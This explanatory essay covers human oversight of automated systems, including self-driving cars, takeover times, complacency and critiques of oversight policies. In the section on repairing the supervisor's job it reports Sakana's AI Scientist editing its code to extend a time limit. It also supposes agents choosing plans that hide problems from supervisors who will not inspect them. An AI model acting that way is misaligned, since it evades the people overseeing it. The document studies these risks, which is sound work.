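# Human oversight of automated systems that fail fast or fail rarely

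## What supervising an automated system requires

Human oversight is the arrangements by which people notice, understand, stop or correct what an automated system does. It is much older than artificial intelligence and includes pilots watching autopilots and control-room staff watching reactors and chemical plants. The supervisor is the person whose job is to watch and intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats oversight as a deliberate activity that an organisation has to assign people to and train them for, and judges it by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This standard is demanding because a supervisor can be present, willing and formally in charge and still prevent no harm. Some failures do their damage before anyone could react, and others are so rare that the supervisor has stopped expecting them.

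### A driver and a car that steers itself

Tesla's driving software, for example, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the person at the wheel must watch the road for the whole journey and remains responsible for the car, because it is a Level 2 system on the 0-to-5 scale engineers use to grade vehicle automation. Tesla calls the software Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in the United States, but renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe after Germany called the old name misleading (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). Some owners use it for 95% of their trips, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). Tesla has advertised it with a 93-year-old driver, who must watch the road like anyone else under the company's fine print (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes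 seniors safer*).

*Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) relays one driver's account of a Tesla that failed to stop at an active railway crossing and nearly drove into a train. A driver in this situation has to notice that the warning lights are on and the car is not slowing, then judge whether it will brake late or not at all. The driver then has to decide whether to brake, steer away, or wait another second for the software to respond. Finally, the driver has to press the pedal and the car has to slow down. A delay at any stage leaves less time for the later ones. Gaube and colleagues describe nearly the same sequence (monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene) and draw it as a loop, because each intervention changes the situation that the supervisor then has to watch.

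### Approving, watching and reviewing

The driver supervises the car while it acts, but other supervisors step in before or after the system acts. When a person must approve each action beforehand, the system only proposes it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that assesses university applications, whose recommendations an admissions committee can disregard. When a person reviews an action after it has taken effect, they can only reverse it or change the system for the future, as an engineer does when retraining a medical model whose accuracy has drifted.

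*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) divides oversight by the stages of a system's life: design time, run time and inspection time. Approving an action and watching it unfold both belong to run time, but only approval makes the machine wait. Waiting removes the time pressure on the overseer but limits the machine to human speed. It does nothing about the inattention that can set in when failures are rare, since a committee that has found no fault in a long run of recommendations may sign the next one unread. Reviewing an action afterwards helps the victim only if someone can undo the harm, which is possible for a wrong grade but not for a collision.

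Checking takes time even when nothing is moving. Faas and colleagues gave participants 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many checked every answer in turn and found this ineffective and frustrating.

### The time margin and the missed-failure rate

Speed and rarity are different threats, and each needs its own measure. For speed, let *H* be the time from the first detectable sign of a failure to irreversible harm. Let *n*, *u*, *d* and *a* be the times the supervisor needs to notice, understand, decide and act, where *a* includes the time the intervention takes to work. The time margin is then

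*M* = *H* − (*n* + *u* + *d* + *a*).

The supervisor can prevent the harm if *M* is positive; otherwise, the harm happens before the supervisor can stop it. *H* depends on the failure and its surroundings, and the other four terms depend mostly on the supervisor and the equipment.

*H* starts at the first *detectable* sign, which may come long after the fault itself. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) points out that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for a drifting variable, so that no trend appears until the drift is beyond control. Even a slow fault can therefore leave the supervisor with very little time.

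For rarity, let *f* be how often the system fails, per mile or per hour or per thousand decisions, and let *m* be the share of those failures that the supervisor does not catch in time. The missed-failure rate is

*R* = *f* × *m*.

Making a system more reliable lowers its failure rate, *f*. The rate of missed failures, *R*, may not fall with it, because supervisors may grow less watchful as failures become rarer, which raises *m*, the share of failures they miss. *R* falls only if *m* grows by a smaller factor than *f* shrinks. But since *m* cannot exceed 1, *R* can never exceed *f*, so a system that fails rarely enough is safe even if its supervisor misses every failure. The experiments on complacency address how much *m* actually rises.

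The two measures are connected. If we count a supervisor who never notices a failure, or who responds wrongly, as taking forever, then *m* is the share of failures for which *M* is zero or less. Fast failures lower *M* by reducing *H*, and high reliability lowers it by increasing *n*, because people who don't expect a failure are slow to look for one. *R* counts a scraped bumper the same as a death, and neither measure penalizes the supervisor for needless interventions such as braking hard on a clear road.

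### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge wrote about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She argued that a designer who thinks people are unreliable automates everything possible and leaves people the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Those tasks include the hardest part of the job, which is recognising that the automatic system has gone wrong and then taking over from it.

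Automation makes people worse at takeovers, in which control passes from the machine to a person during operation. In Bainbridge's example, an experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and in few actions, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. This physical skill fades without use, so someone who has spent years watching may be a beginner again when they have to take over. They also lack a sense of the plant's current state. People who ran plants by hand used to come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to take over at once acts on minimal information. Takeovers also tend to happen when something is already wrong, so they require unusual actions and more skill than average. Strauch's 2017 tribute, also titled *Ironies of Automation*, adds that even a fully proficient person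 would struggle then, because the anomaly may already have exceeded what the automation could handle.

Bainbridge also argued that people cannot check a computer's decisions in real time. If engineers can specify a decision completely, a computer will make it faster than a person, take more factors into account and apply more exact criteria. The supervisor therefore cannot confirm that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But where the computer is used because human judgement was not good enough, the supervisor has no better standard to judge by, and Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task".

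This argument is most convincing where the only way to check an answer is to work it out again, and less convincing where a bad result is easy to see. A driver cannot recompute the car's path many times a second but does not need to, because a train across the road is enough to show that the path is wrong. However, the driver gets no early warning, because an error in the computation becomes visible only when the car moves wrongly or fails to slow down. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect that drivers will have little time to react, but it does not show that they cannot supervise the car.

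Bainbridge's practical advice also depended on how quickly a failure develops. People can shut a process down by hand if it can safely keep running for several minutes while they work out what is happening. For failures that develop within a few seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

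### Four difficulties at the wheel

Bainbridge's account combines several distinct problems. Later writing on the "control problem", the tendency of people to lose control of machines that mostly work, separates four that can all affect the same driver: capacity, attention, attitude and keeping skills current.

Capacity determines what a person can follow. The driver sees the road and feels the car move, but cannot see how the software turns camera images into steering. At the crossing, the driver cannot tell whether the software has failed to detect the lights or has detected them and will brake late. Attention determines how long a person can keep looking for something that rarely happens. After forty miles of empty motorway, the driver may still be looking at the road but thinking about something else.

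A supervisor's attitude depends on whether they believe the system will fail. A driver whose car has stopped at every crossing for a year comes to think that it always will, and looks at a phone on the approach. The driver is able to pay attention but sees no reason to. A less reliable car would not cause this problem, because few people look at their phones in a car that swerves every mile.

The loss of skill is harder to notice. An owner who lets the car drive 95% of trips practices steering and emergency braking only on the other 5%. Bainbridge was more worried about the next generation. The supervisors of 1983 relied on what they had learned when they ran their plants by hand, and their successors would have no such experience to rely on. The same will be true of people who learn to drive in cars that steer themselves.

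The four also make one another worse. A driver who cannot follow what the software is doing has little basis for questioning their growing trust in it, and doubts about their own rusty skills give drivers another reason not to take over.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues take the main aim of supervision to be reducing risk, and they argue that a supervisor is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

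The supervisor needs *causal power*, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A supervisor lacks this power if the stop button does not work, or if the workplace ignores their input by default. Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options". The supervisor also needs *epistemic access*, which means knowing enough about the situation, including some action that would avert the risk. *Self-control* is the ability to choose a course of action and carry it through. Alcohol and lack of sleep can remove it, and so can the job itself. Sterz and colleagues give the example of supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which is so uneventful that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. *Fitting intentions* means that the supervisor wants to reduce the risk and does not care more about, say, finishing the work quickly.

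A sober, well-meaning driver with a clear windscreen and a working brake seems to meet all four conditions. Time pressure can remove two of them even when nothing about the driver or the car has changed. With only a few seconds left, the driver may not work out what is wrong, and would then lack epistemic access. If the chance to intervene lasts a split second, the driver lacks causal power, because pressing the brake makes no difference even though it works. A negative time margin can therefore turn a working brake into a pseudo-option. Time pressure does not necessarily remove self-control, however. Sterz and colleagues count someone who hits the stop button by reflex, milliseconds before a factory robot injures a worker, as having made a real decision.

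All four conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much of each is enough in a given setting. An inspector can use their list to decide what to look for in a driver's seat or a control room, but still needs measurements to know whether the conditions are met. They also hold that the first three conditions make a person morally responsible. This has awkward consequences for laws such as the European Union's AI Act, which require people to oversee high-risk systems.

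### Vigilance decrement, complacency and automation bias

A supervisor with every means of stopping a failure can still miss it. Psychologists have three terms for how this happens. One is the *vigilance decrement*, the fall in detection of rare signals as a watch goes on. Interest in it goes back to the radar operators of the Second World War. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the laboratory work to N. H. Mackworth, who found a robust decline after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, which suggests that written instructions to stay alert may not help. *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* (2023) reports that in more demanding tasks the decline can begin after as little as five minutes.

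Bainbridge, citing Mackworth, claimed that nobody can keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. That is a little too strong, since the experiments show detection becoming less likely and recovering after a break. Researchers also disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory separates an observer's sensitivity (how well they can tell a signal from background) from their criterion (how much evidence they want before they report one). Klein and Feltmate describe early experiments by Broadbent and Gregory in which the criterion became stricter, and others by J. Mackworth and Taylor in which sensitivity fell. A third possibility is that people sometimes stop looking for a while.

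*Automation complacency* is checking a system less because it has been reliable. It comes from the system's record rather than from how long a person has been watching, so it can be present in the first minute of a drive. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (2017) makes the same distinction, and reports that people working with systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error. Parasuraman and Manzey's review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Sterz and colleagues observe that it is rational to turn to other work when a system performs well.

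*Automation bias* is accepting a system's output against other available evidence, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. It overlaps with complacency, and Parasuraman and Manzey explain both with one model of attention, but it can affect a person who is looking straight at the problem. The driver of an automated car may see lights flashing at a crossing, feel the car hold its speed, and conclude that the signal must be faulty. A camera that checks whether drivers have their eyes on the road would catch a driver looking at a phone, but not this one.

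## Three positions on whether people can supervise

Nearly everyone who studies human oversight accepts that supervisors get bored, trust reliable machines too much and accept bad advice from them. They disagree about the remedy. Some writers would stop counting a human supervisor as a safeguard. Others think that organisations have designed the supervisor's job badly and could design it well. A third group would have people set the goals and limits in advance and let machines respond when a failure occurs.

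### Green's case against relying on a supervisor

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use. He uses "human oversight" narrowly to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. One example is a judge deciding whether to follow an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial.

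Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, does. An agency can avoid such a rule by having someone sign each decision. Another fourteen stress that the human decision-maker is free to depart from the algorithm. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input, which roughly means that the person can overrule the algorithm, understands how it works and weighs other information.

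Green's argument against all three kinds of policy runs as follows.

1. A human supervisor protects people from a bad algorithm only if the supervisor can tell its good outputs from its bad ones and overrule the bad ones.
2. Most research finds that people cannot do this reliably, even when they have the authority to overrule the algorithm and an explanation of its output.
3. Lawmakers, courts and agencies still treat the supervisor's presence as a reason to permit algorithms they would otherwise distrust.
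4. When one of these algorithms does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the supervisor.
5. Oversight policies therefore make flawed algorithms easier to adopt without making them safer, and governments should presume that human oversight does not work until someone shows that it does.

The evidence for the second premise includes cases of people trusting algorithms too much and of people wrongly overruling them. Police in London, watching a live facial recognition system, judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule recommendations to release defendants, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Frequent disagreement with an algorithm therefore doesn't prove that supervision is working, although some European guidance treats it as a sign of real human involvement. Green thinks an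 agency should improve or abandon an algorithm that people often have to overrule. He also reports a counterexample to the premise, in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

For the third premise, Green discusses *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. The court was worried that COMPAS might be inaccurate and might violate due process, but a judge's discretion does not fix either problem.

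The fourth premise is based partly on a wrongful arrest in Detroit, where police relied on a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the detective because they chose to build and use the system.

Part of the case would hold even if supervisors caught every mistake. Critics of police facial recognition would still object to it as a tool of surveillance, and Green argues that good supervision would make their objection harder to press, because the agency could point to its quality control.

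### What Green would require of institutions

Green wants to put the burden of proof on the agency that wants to use an algorithm, rather than ban algorithms in general or let them run without people. Before adopting an algorithm for a high-stakes decision, the agency would have to explain in writing why it belongs there. Some uses would be forbidden. For the rest, the agency would ask how much individual discretion the decision needs and how well the algorithm has done in rigorous tests.

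People should decide alone when a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. When a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can make most or all of the decisions, and Green warns that too much human involvement could make them worse. In mixed cases, people should keep deciding alone unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.

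An agency that proposes human oversight would also have to show that it works. Researchers would first test the arrangement on laypeople in a laboratory, then on the practitioners who would use it, and the agency would keep monitoring it after adoption. Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Green cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, as a local model. City departments there need the City Council's permission to use surveillance technology.

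An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, written while the European Union was debating its AI Act, also called for randomised controlled trials of human oversight in high-risk uses, and for regulators to bar any system whose biases supervisors could not keep in check. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes a possible test, in which supervisors watch a system for a set time while researchers record whether the supervisors detect faulty outputs and overrule them correctly. A checklist is easier and can confirm that an override button exists, but it doesn't show whether anyone uses the button well. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the phrase "human in the loop". They compare its use to greenwashing because it suggests safety while leaving unclear what the person does.

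Green's evidence comes mostly from decisions about individuals, where people may never discover that a prediction was wrong. A judge who detains someone needlessly does not learn that the person would have come back to court, whereas a driver can see that the car is not stopping for a train. The finding that people cannot supervise may therefore not apply to cars and aircraft, although the demand for proof applies to them as easily as to courts.

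### Repairing the supervisor's job

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, accept much of this diagnosis but draw a different conclusion. They write about AI agents, programs that turn a user's goal into a plan and carry it out by running code, editing files or using websites. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising an agent gradually weakens the abilities that supervision requires.

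Mitchell and colleagues argue that someone has to follow an agent while it works. An agent is useful because it decides its own steps, so developers cannot list everything it might do and test it all before release, and reading the finished output will not catch every error. The person following the agent needs to stay attentive, keep track of what it is doing and know the task well enough to recognise a mistake. According to the research they review, long use of AI systems weakens all of these abilities. Current products make supervision harder still. Some agents produce plans and logs faster than anyone can review them, and ask for approval so often that users stop reading the requests. Experienced programmers cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes.

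Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the industry's present methods undermine the oversight it relies on. They do not consider oversight hopeless, because many of the causes are choices made by developers and employers. Developers decide when an agent stops to ask and what it displays, while employers decide how long a shift lasts and whether staff ever do the task unaided. Both should give the supervisor's needs as much weight as the agent's capabilities. The remedies Mitchell and colleagues list range from compulsory breaks to deliberately planted errors.

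Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, take a similar view after fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Their conditions for effective oversight overlap with those of Sterz and colleagues. The user has to know the system's limits, see what it is doing and be able to control it. Passi and Singh give the example of the AI Scientist, which Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A user who read only the results could easily miss that the system had got round a restriction.

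Some well-known failures of oversight fit this account better than Green's. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes software that Polish job centres used between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to review automated debt notices, but their targets rewarded them for the number they issued. Staff were poorly supported in both cases, so neither shows whether well-supported staff could have done the work.

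### The feedback loop through training

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a danger that has no counterpart in the chemical plants Bainbridge wrote about. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and they often judge deployed agents by how users respond. If a tired supervisor approves a plan because it reads smoothly, and the developer counts that approval as a success, further training will favour plans that tired people approve, such as those with confident summaries and simplified steps that are easy to skim. The next supervisor will find less to question in these plans and approve them more easily, which makes the next round of training data worse.

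This result can arise without anyone intending it, whenever a developer measures approval but what matters is whether the supervisor checked the action and found it correct. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent able to predict what a supervisor will not inspect could choose plans or explanations that hide a problem.

The loop would increase *m*, the share of failures that supervisors miss, while the approval figures improved. A company that judged its oversight by those figures would think its agents were getting better. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want developers to check approvals against a separate measure of how carefully people are reviewing. They describe the loop as potential. They cite evidence for some of its links, such as a study in which users preferred and trusted models that readily agreed with them, but do not demonstrate the whole cycle in a deployed agent.

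Their slogan is also slightly stronger than their evidence supports. Several of the studies they cite are about people who use AI to write essays or code, and whose skills may fade because the AI does the work. An agent's user is usually its supervisor too, so it is reasonable to expect the same effect on those users. The claim needs separate evidence for specialists whose only job is to check agents.

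Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up, and that an agent takes actions the user has to authorise, whereas a search engine returns pages for the user to judge. They also reject the idea that better-trained models will make supervision unnecessary, arguing that training on human preferences depends on the same people whose judgement is deteriorating.

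*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper about policing, raises a harder objection. A person overseeing a narrow tool only has to decide whether its output makes sense in the wider situation. General-purpose AI does the analysis itself, and checking that analysis properly takes the time and expertise that the police adopted the AI to save. If so, an organisation can't have both full oversight and the full savings.

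Mitchell and colleagues' partial answer is to reserve people's attention for the decisions that need judgement and let machines check the rest. That works if somebody can identify those decisions in advance. Passi and Singh likewise want users to set an agent's task, constraints and permissions before it starts, a practice they call steering. Under both proposals, the supervisor does some of the work before anything goes wrong.

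### Leaving the moment of failure to machines

Writers on the control problem go further in this direction because they see no way to remove complacency, which affects experts as much as novices and is largely resistant to training. They would instead arrange the work so that complacency does little harm.

Their argument depends on when complacency occurs. People stay alert when a system fails often, and they have almost nothing to catch when it almost never fails. The dangerous systems lie in between, where failures are rare enough that people stop watching but common enough that they still need to watch. For high-stakes work, these writers therefore recommend three options, some of which an organisation can combine.

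An organisation can wait until the system is nearly perfect. Drivers do not watch an automatic gearbox in case it picks the wrong gear, and nobody thinks they should. Their complete complacency does no harm because the gearbox rarely fails, and they cannot miss more failures than occur.

These writers describe the threshold both as near-perfect and as better than human, but the two standards can differ greatly. They cite software that predicted US Supreme Court rulings correctly 75% of the time, compared with 60% for a group of legal experts, which means it outperformed the experts but was still wrong in a quarter of cases. Complacency is harmless when a machine is nearly perfect, because so little goes wrong. If the machine merely outperforms the experts, complacency is harmless only if they could not have corrected its mistakes without adding at least as many of their own.

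The organisation can also divide the task, giving the machine the parts it does almost perfectly and leaving the rest to people as active work. At a border, an automatic gate can check passports while officers and sniffer dogs deal with other parts of the decision. This works only if the gate is reliable enough for the officers to ignore. If it were just fairly good, an officer would have to watch it while doing other work, which is when complacency is worst.

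New Zealand's accident compensation scheme is the main example of a divided task. It handled about two million claims a year and accepted about 96% of them. In 2018 it was planning software that could approve simple claims and would pass the rest to staff, so only staff could decline a claim. A mistaken approval costs the scheme money, but a mistaken refusal could leave an injured person without cover. The design protected claimants without requiring anyone to catch the software's errors as they happened.

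The remaining option is a tool weak enough that people do not come to rely on it. For example, a score that predicts reoffending may draw on databases no judge could search, so it can add information even if it is often wrong. The judge still makes the whole decision and treats the score as one more piece of evidence. Proponents of this option warn that people may come to trust a gradually improving tool before anyone notices the danger.

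Green's evidence raises a further doubt about weak tools, which is that people don't always notice when a tool is weak. The London police trusted facial recognition matches far more than their accuracy justified, and in experiments people gave more weight to risk after seeing a risk score. The option requires a tool whose weakness is obvious to the people using it, and there are far fewer of those than there are weak tools.

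These options mainly address rare failures. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes a related case about fast ones. It treats human approval of every action as an extreme form of oversight that removes most of the benefit of automation, so either the approvals become a formality or a less careful competitor wins. Where a task needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and people keep control of the whole. Automatic safeguards halt, slow or limit the system when a person could not act in time. A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and a circuit breaker stops it when it crosses a preset limit. People choose the limits, audit the system and intervene when monitoring shows that they need to.

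Bainbridge gave much the same advice for failures that develop within seconds. But a preset limit covers only the dangers someone thought of. A cap on an agent's spending, for example, will not stop it from deleting the wrong file. A supervisor with half a second to react would not stop it either, so the safeguard is still the better choice for fast failures. For slow failures that nobody foresaw, an organisation may have only its people to rely on, so they need to be good at the job that Mitchell and colleagues want to repair.

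### Shared diagnoses and different remedies

All of these writers agree that appointing a supervisor does not by itself make a system safe. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) offers the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer cannot, in practice, exercise independent judgement. It recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection they need. Green could accept such a test as part of the proof he asks agencies to provide, and Mitchell and colleagues could use it to find out what to fix.

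There is also wide agreement that a supervisor cannot make up for a bad system. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) advises against putting a system into production while it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. This advice is close to Green's view of algorithms that people must often overrule. It is hard to reconcile with the idea of using weak tools to keep people alert, since such tools stay safe only because people keep correcting them. But the checklist also recommends workload limits, rest periods and simulated faults, which belong to the programme of repair.

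Green, Mitchell and colleagues, and the writers on the control problem all draw on Bainbridge. Green takes the "impossible task" as a reason to doubt that training or design could fully fix human oversight. Mitchell and colleagues treat the loss of skill and attention as damage that practice and rest can limit. The writers on the control problem treat complacency as a permanent human trait and design around it. Evidence that supervisors do badly under present conditions fits all three readings, so choosing between them requires evidence about what happens when those conditions change.

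### The questions that divide them

Four questions separate these positions, and the answers may differ between a car, a cockpit and a courtroom.

1. Is there time to intervene? If a failure does its harm before a person can notice and act, no amount of rest or training will help. The choice is then between an automatic safeguard and not using the system. The plan to repair the supervisor's job needs a positive time margin, or an agent that waits for approval before its most dangerous actions.

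2. Does higher reliability make supervision worse? Passi and Singh agree with the writers on the control problem that dependable systems are harder to supervise. What they leave open is whether the effect is large enough to stop the missed-failure rate from falling.

3. Can design and training keep supervisors effective? Mitchell and colleagues are betting that they can. Green calls this an open empirical question and expects some improvement but no complete cure. Large gains that lasted for years in real workplaces would count heavily against treating complacency as fixed. Gains that disappeared once the novelty wore off would support it.

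4. Do people improve on the machine alone? A supervisor who catches some errors may also overrule correct decisions. Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, argues that people using decision-support systems mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so follow AI advice least when it would help them most. He concludes that they should sometimes commit in advance to following it, as Odysseus had himself bound to the mast. If he is right, a supervisor with plenty of time and a well-designed job could still make the results worse.

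## Is there time to intervene?

A car travelling at an ordinary motorway speed of 30 metres a second (108 kilometres an hour) covers 150 metres in 5 seconds. If the driver first sees a stationary lorry at that distance, *H*, the time from the first detectable sign to the harm, is 5 seconds. If the only sign is a warning 1 second before impact, the car is already 30 metres from the lorry when the warning comes.

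Braking uses up part of those 5 seconds. Hard braking on a dry road slows a car by about 7 metres a second every second, so a car doing 30 metres a second needs about 64 metres to stop. Without braking, it would cover that distance in 2.1 seconds, so the driver has the other 2.9 to notice the lorry and get a foot to the pedal.

With 1 second of warning, the time margin is negative even if the driver brakes immediately, and the car would hit the lorry at about 22 metres a second. Steering around the lorry can take less distance than stopping, but it works only if the next lane is free and the driver knows it is.

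A slightly negative margin can still leave time to reduce the harm. Someone who takes 3.5 seconds to reach the brake hits the lorry at about 16 metres a second, with less than a third of the energy of a full-speed crash.

### How long drivers take

Researchers start measuring takeover time at a request, such as a chime or a message, or at a critical event on the road, and stop when the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. Takeover time therefore includes noticing, understanding and deciding, but not the 2.1 seconds of braking.

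*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026). A driver who took 2.72 seconds would stop about 4 metres short of the lorry. Most people would be a little quicker, because the mean is pulled up by a few very slow drivers, who would crash.

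Some drivers take much longer than others to resume control of an automated car when nothing is urgent. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, tested 26 drivers aged 20 to 52 in a simulator at 70 miles an hour, with and without a distracting task (described in Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*). The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports the researchers' advice that designers should plan for this range as well as for the average.

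However, that driver might have taken over in less than 25.7 seconds in an emergency, because people tend to use the time they have. In the earlier studies that Eriksson and Stanton reviewed, drivers with 3 seconds available took 1.14 seconds on average, and drivers with 7 seconds took 3.04. In another experiment, people given a 60-second countdown took nearly 20 seconds. Zhang and colleagues therefore want future research to separate drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do so.

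They also found that people took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they were not holding a device or looking at something else, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. Drivers who had already taken over in the same experiment were faster too. Age had no consistent effect. The findings on requests and practice suggest that the supervisor of a Level 2 car may be slower to take over, because they may get no request at all and may not have had to take over for months.

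Nearly all of these experiments took place in simulators. For real cars, Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The overall average was 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the pooled experiments. Ordinary owners may take longer, since people driving cars for a manufacturer may well expect to take over.

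### Touching the controls and understanding the road

Drivers can have their hands on the wheel without knowing where the other cars are. Liang and colleagues distinguish two events that researchers have treated as the start of manual driving. One is the first physical sign of readiness, such as putting hands back on the wheel. The other is the first conscious input, which researchers usually identify by the wheel turning more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moving more than 10% of its travel.

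The traffic situation hardly affects how long drivers take to show the first sign of readiness, perhaps because that response is mostly reflex, but it does affect how long they take to make their first conscious input. In one experiment, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds to make that input in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic, presumably because they needed the extra time to work out what was around them.

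Even drivers who consciously take control can do so before they understand the scene. Many experiments give drivers 7 seconds between the request to take over and the point where the automation can no longer cope. In one, drivers took over after an average of 2.89 seconds, with about 4 seconds left, but the experimenters found that they still had a poor grasp of the situation.

Liang and colleagues estimated how much extra time drivers need by comparing the notice that various studies recommend with the takeover times the same studies measured. On average, the takeover took 2.65 seconds and the recommended notice was 6 seconds longer. That makes the average recommended notice almost 9 seconds, in which a car moving at 30 metres a second travels 260 metres. The recommendations ranged from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because the studies used different standards for a good takeover.

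The table below gives the time margin at 30 metres a second for three drivers: one who matches the manufacturers' average, one who matches the average of the pooled experiments, and the slowest driver in an experiment that gave 10 seconds' notice. Each figure allows 2.1 seconds for braking.

| Notice before impact | Takeover in 1.14 s | Takeover in 2.72 s | Takeover in 6.7 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s (30 m) | −2.3 s | −3.9 s | −7.8 s |
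| 5 s (150 m) | +1.7 s | +0.1 s | −3.8 s |
| 10 s (300 m) | +6.7 s | +5.1 s | +1.2 s |

One second is too short for any of the three drivers to intervene, and 10 seconds is enough for all of them. With 5 seconds, the outcome depends on who is driving and what they were doing when the lorry came into view.

### Autopilot drivers who had time

Crash records show how much time real drivers had to intervene. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, spent almost three years investigating Autopilot, Tesla's older Level 2 system, which keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the car in front. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) closed the investigation in April 2024. Investigators reviewed 956 crashes and excluded 489, mostly because there was too little data, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. In 211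 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path.

For 109 of these frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an engaged driver would have been able to see the hazard (NHTSA, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024). The hazard was visible for at least 10 seconds in 19 crashes, for 5 to 10 seconds in 40, for 2 to 5 seconds in 42 and for less than 2 seconds in 8. More than half of the drivers therefore had at least 5 seconds.

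Few drivers used the time they had to react. Investigators could reconstruct the driver's response in 135 incidents, and in 82% of them the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all. The figure for steering was 78%. In July 2023, a Model Y travelling at highway speed in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a lorry turning across its path, and someone died. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time to avoid it. It had reached much the same conclusion about a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, in which the lorry should have been visible for at least 7 seconds.

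The pattern extends beyond Tesla. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, examined two fatal crashes from early 2024 in which Ford cars in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at highway speed.

These figures don't measure how often supervision fails, because they leave out drivers who braked in time to avoid a crash. They do show that many of the drivers who crashed had enough time to react. These drivers had also passed the checks Tesla then used to make sure that people were paying attention. NHTSA blamed a mismatch between those weak checks and how much of the driving Autopilot did. It also criticised Autopilot for resisting drivers' attempts to steer and then switching off its own steering, which could discourage them from taking part. In rival systems that NHTSA tested, lane-keeping paused while the driver steered and then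 resumed.

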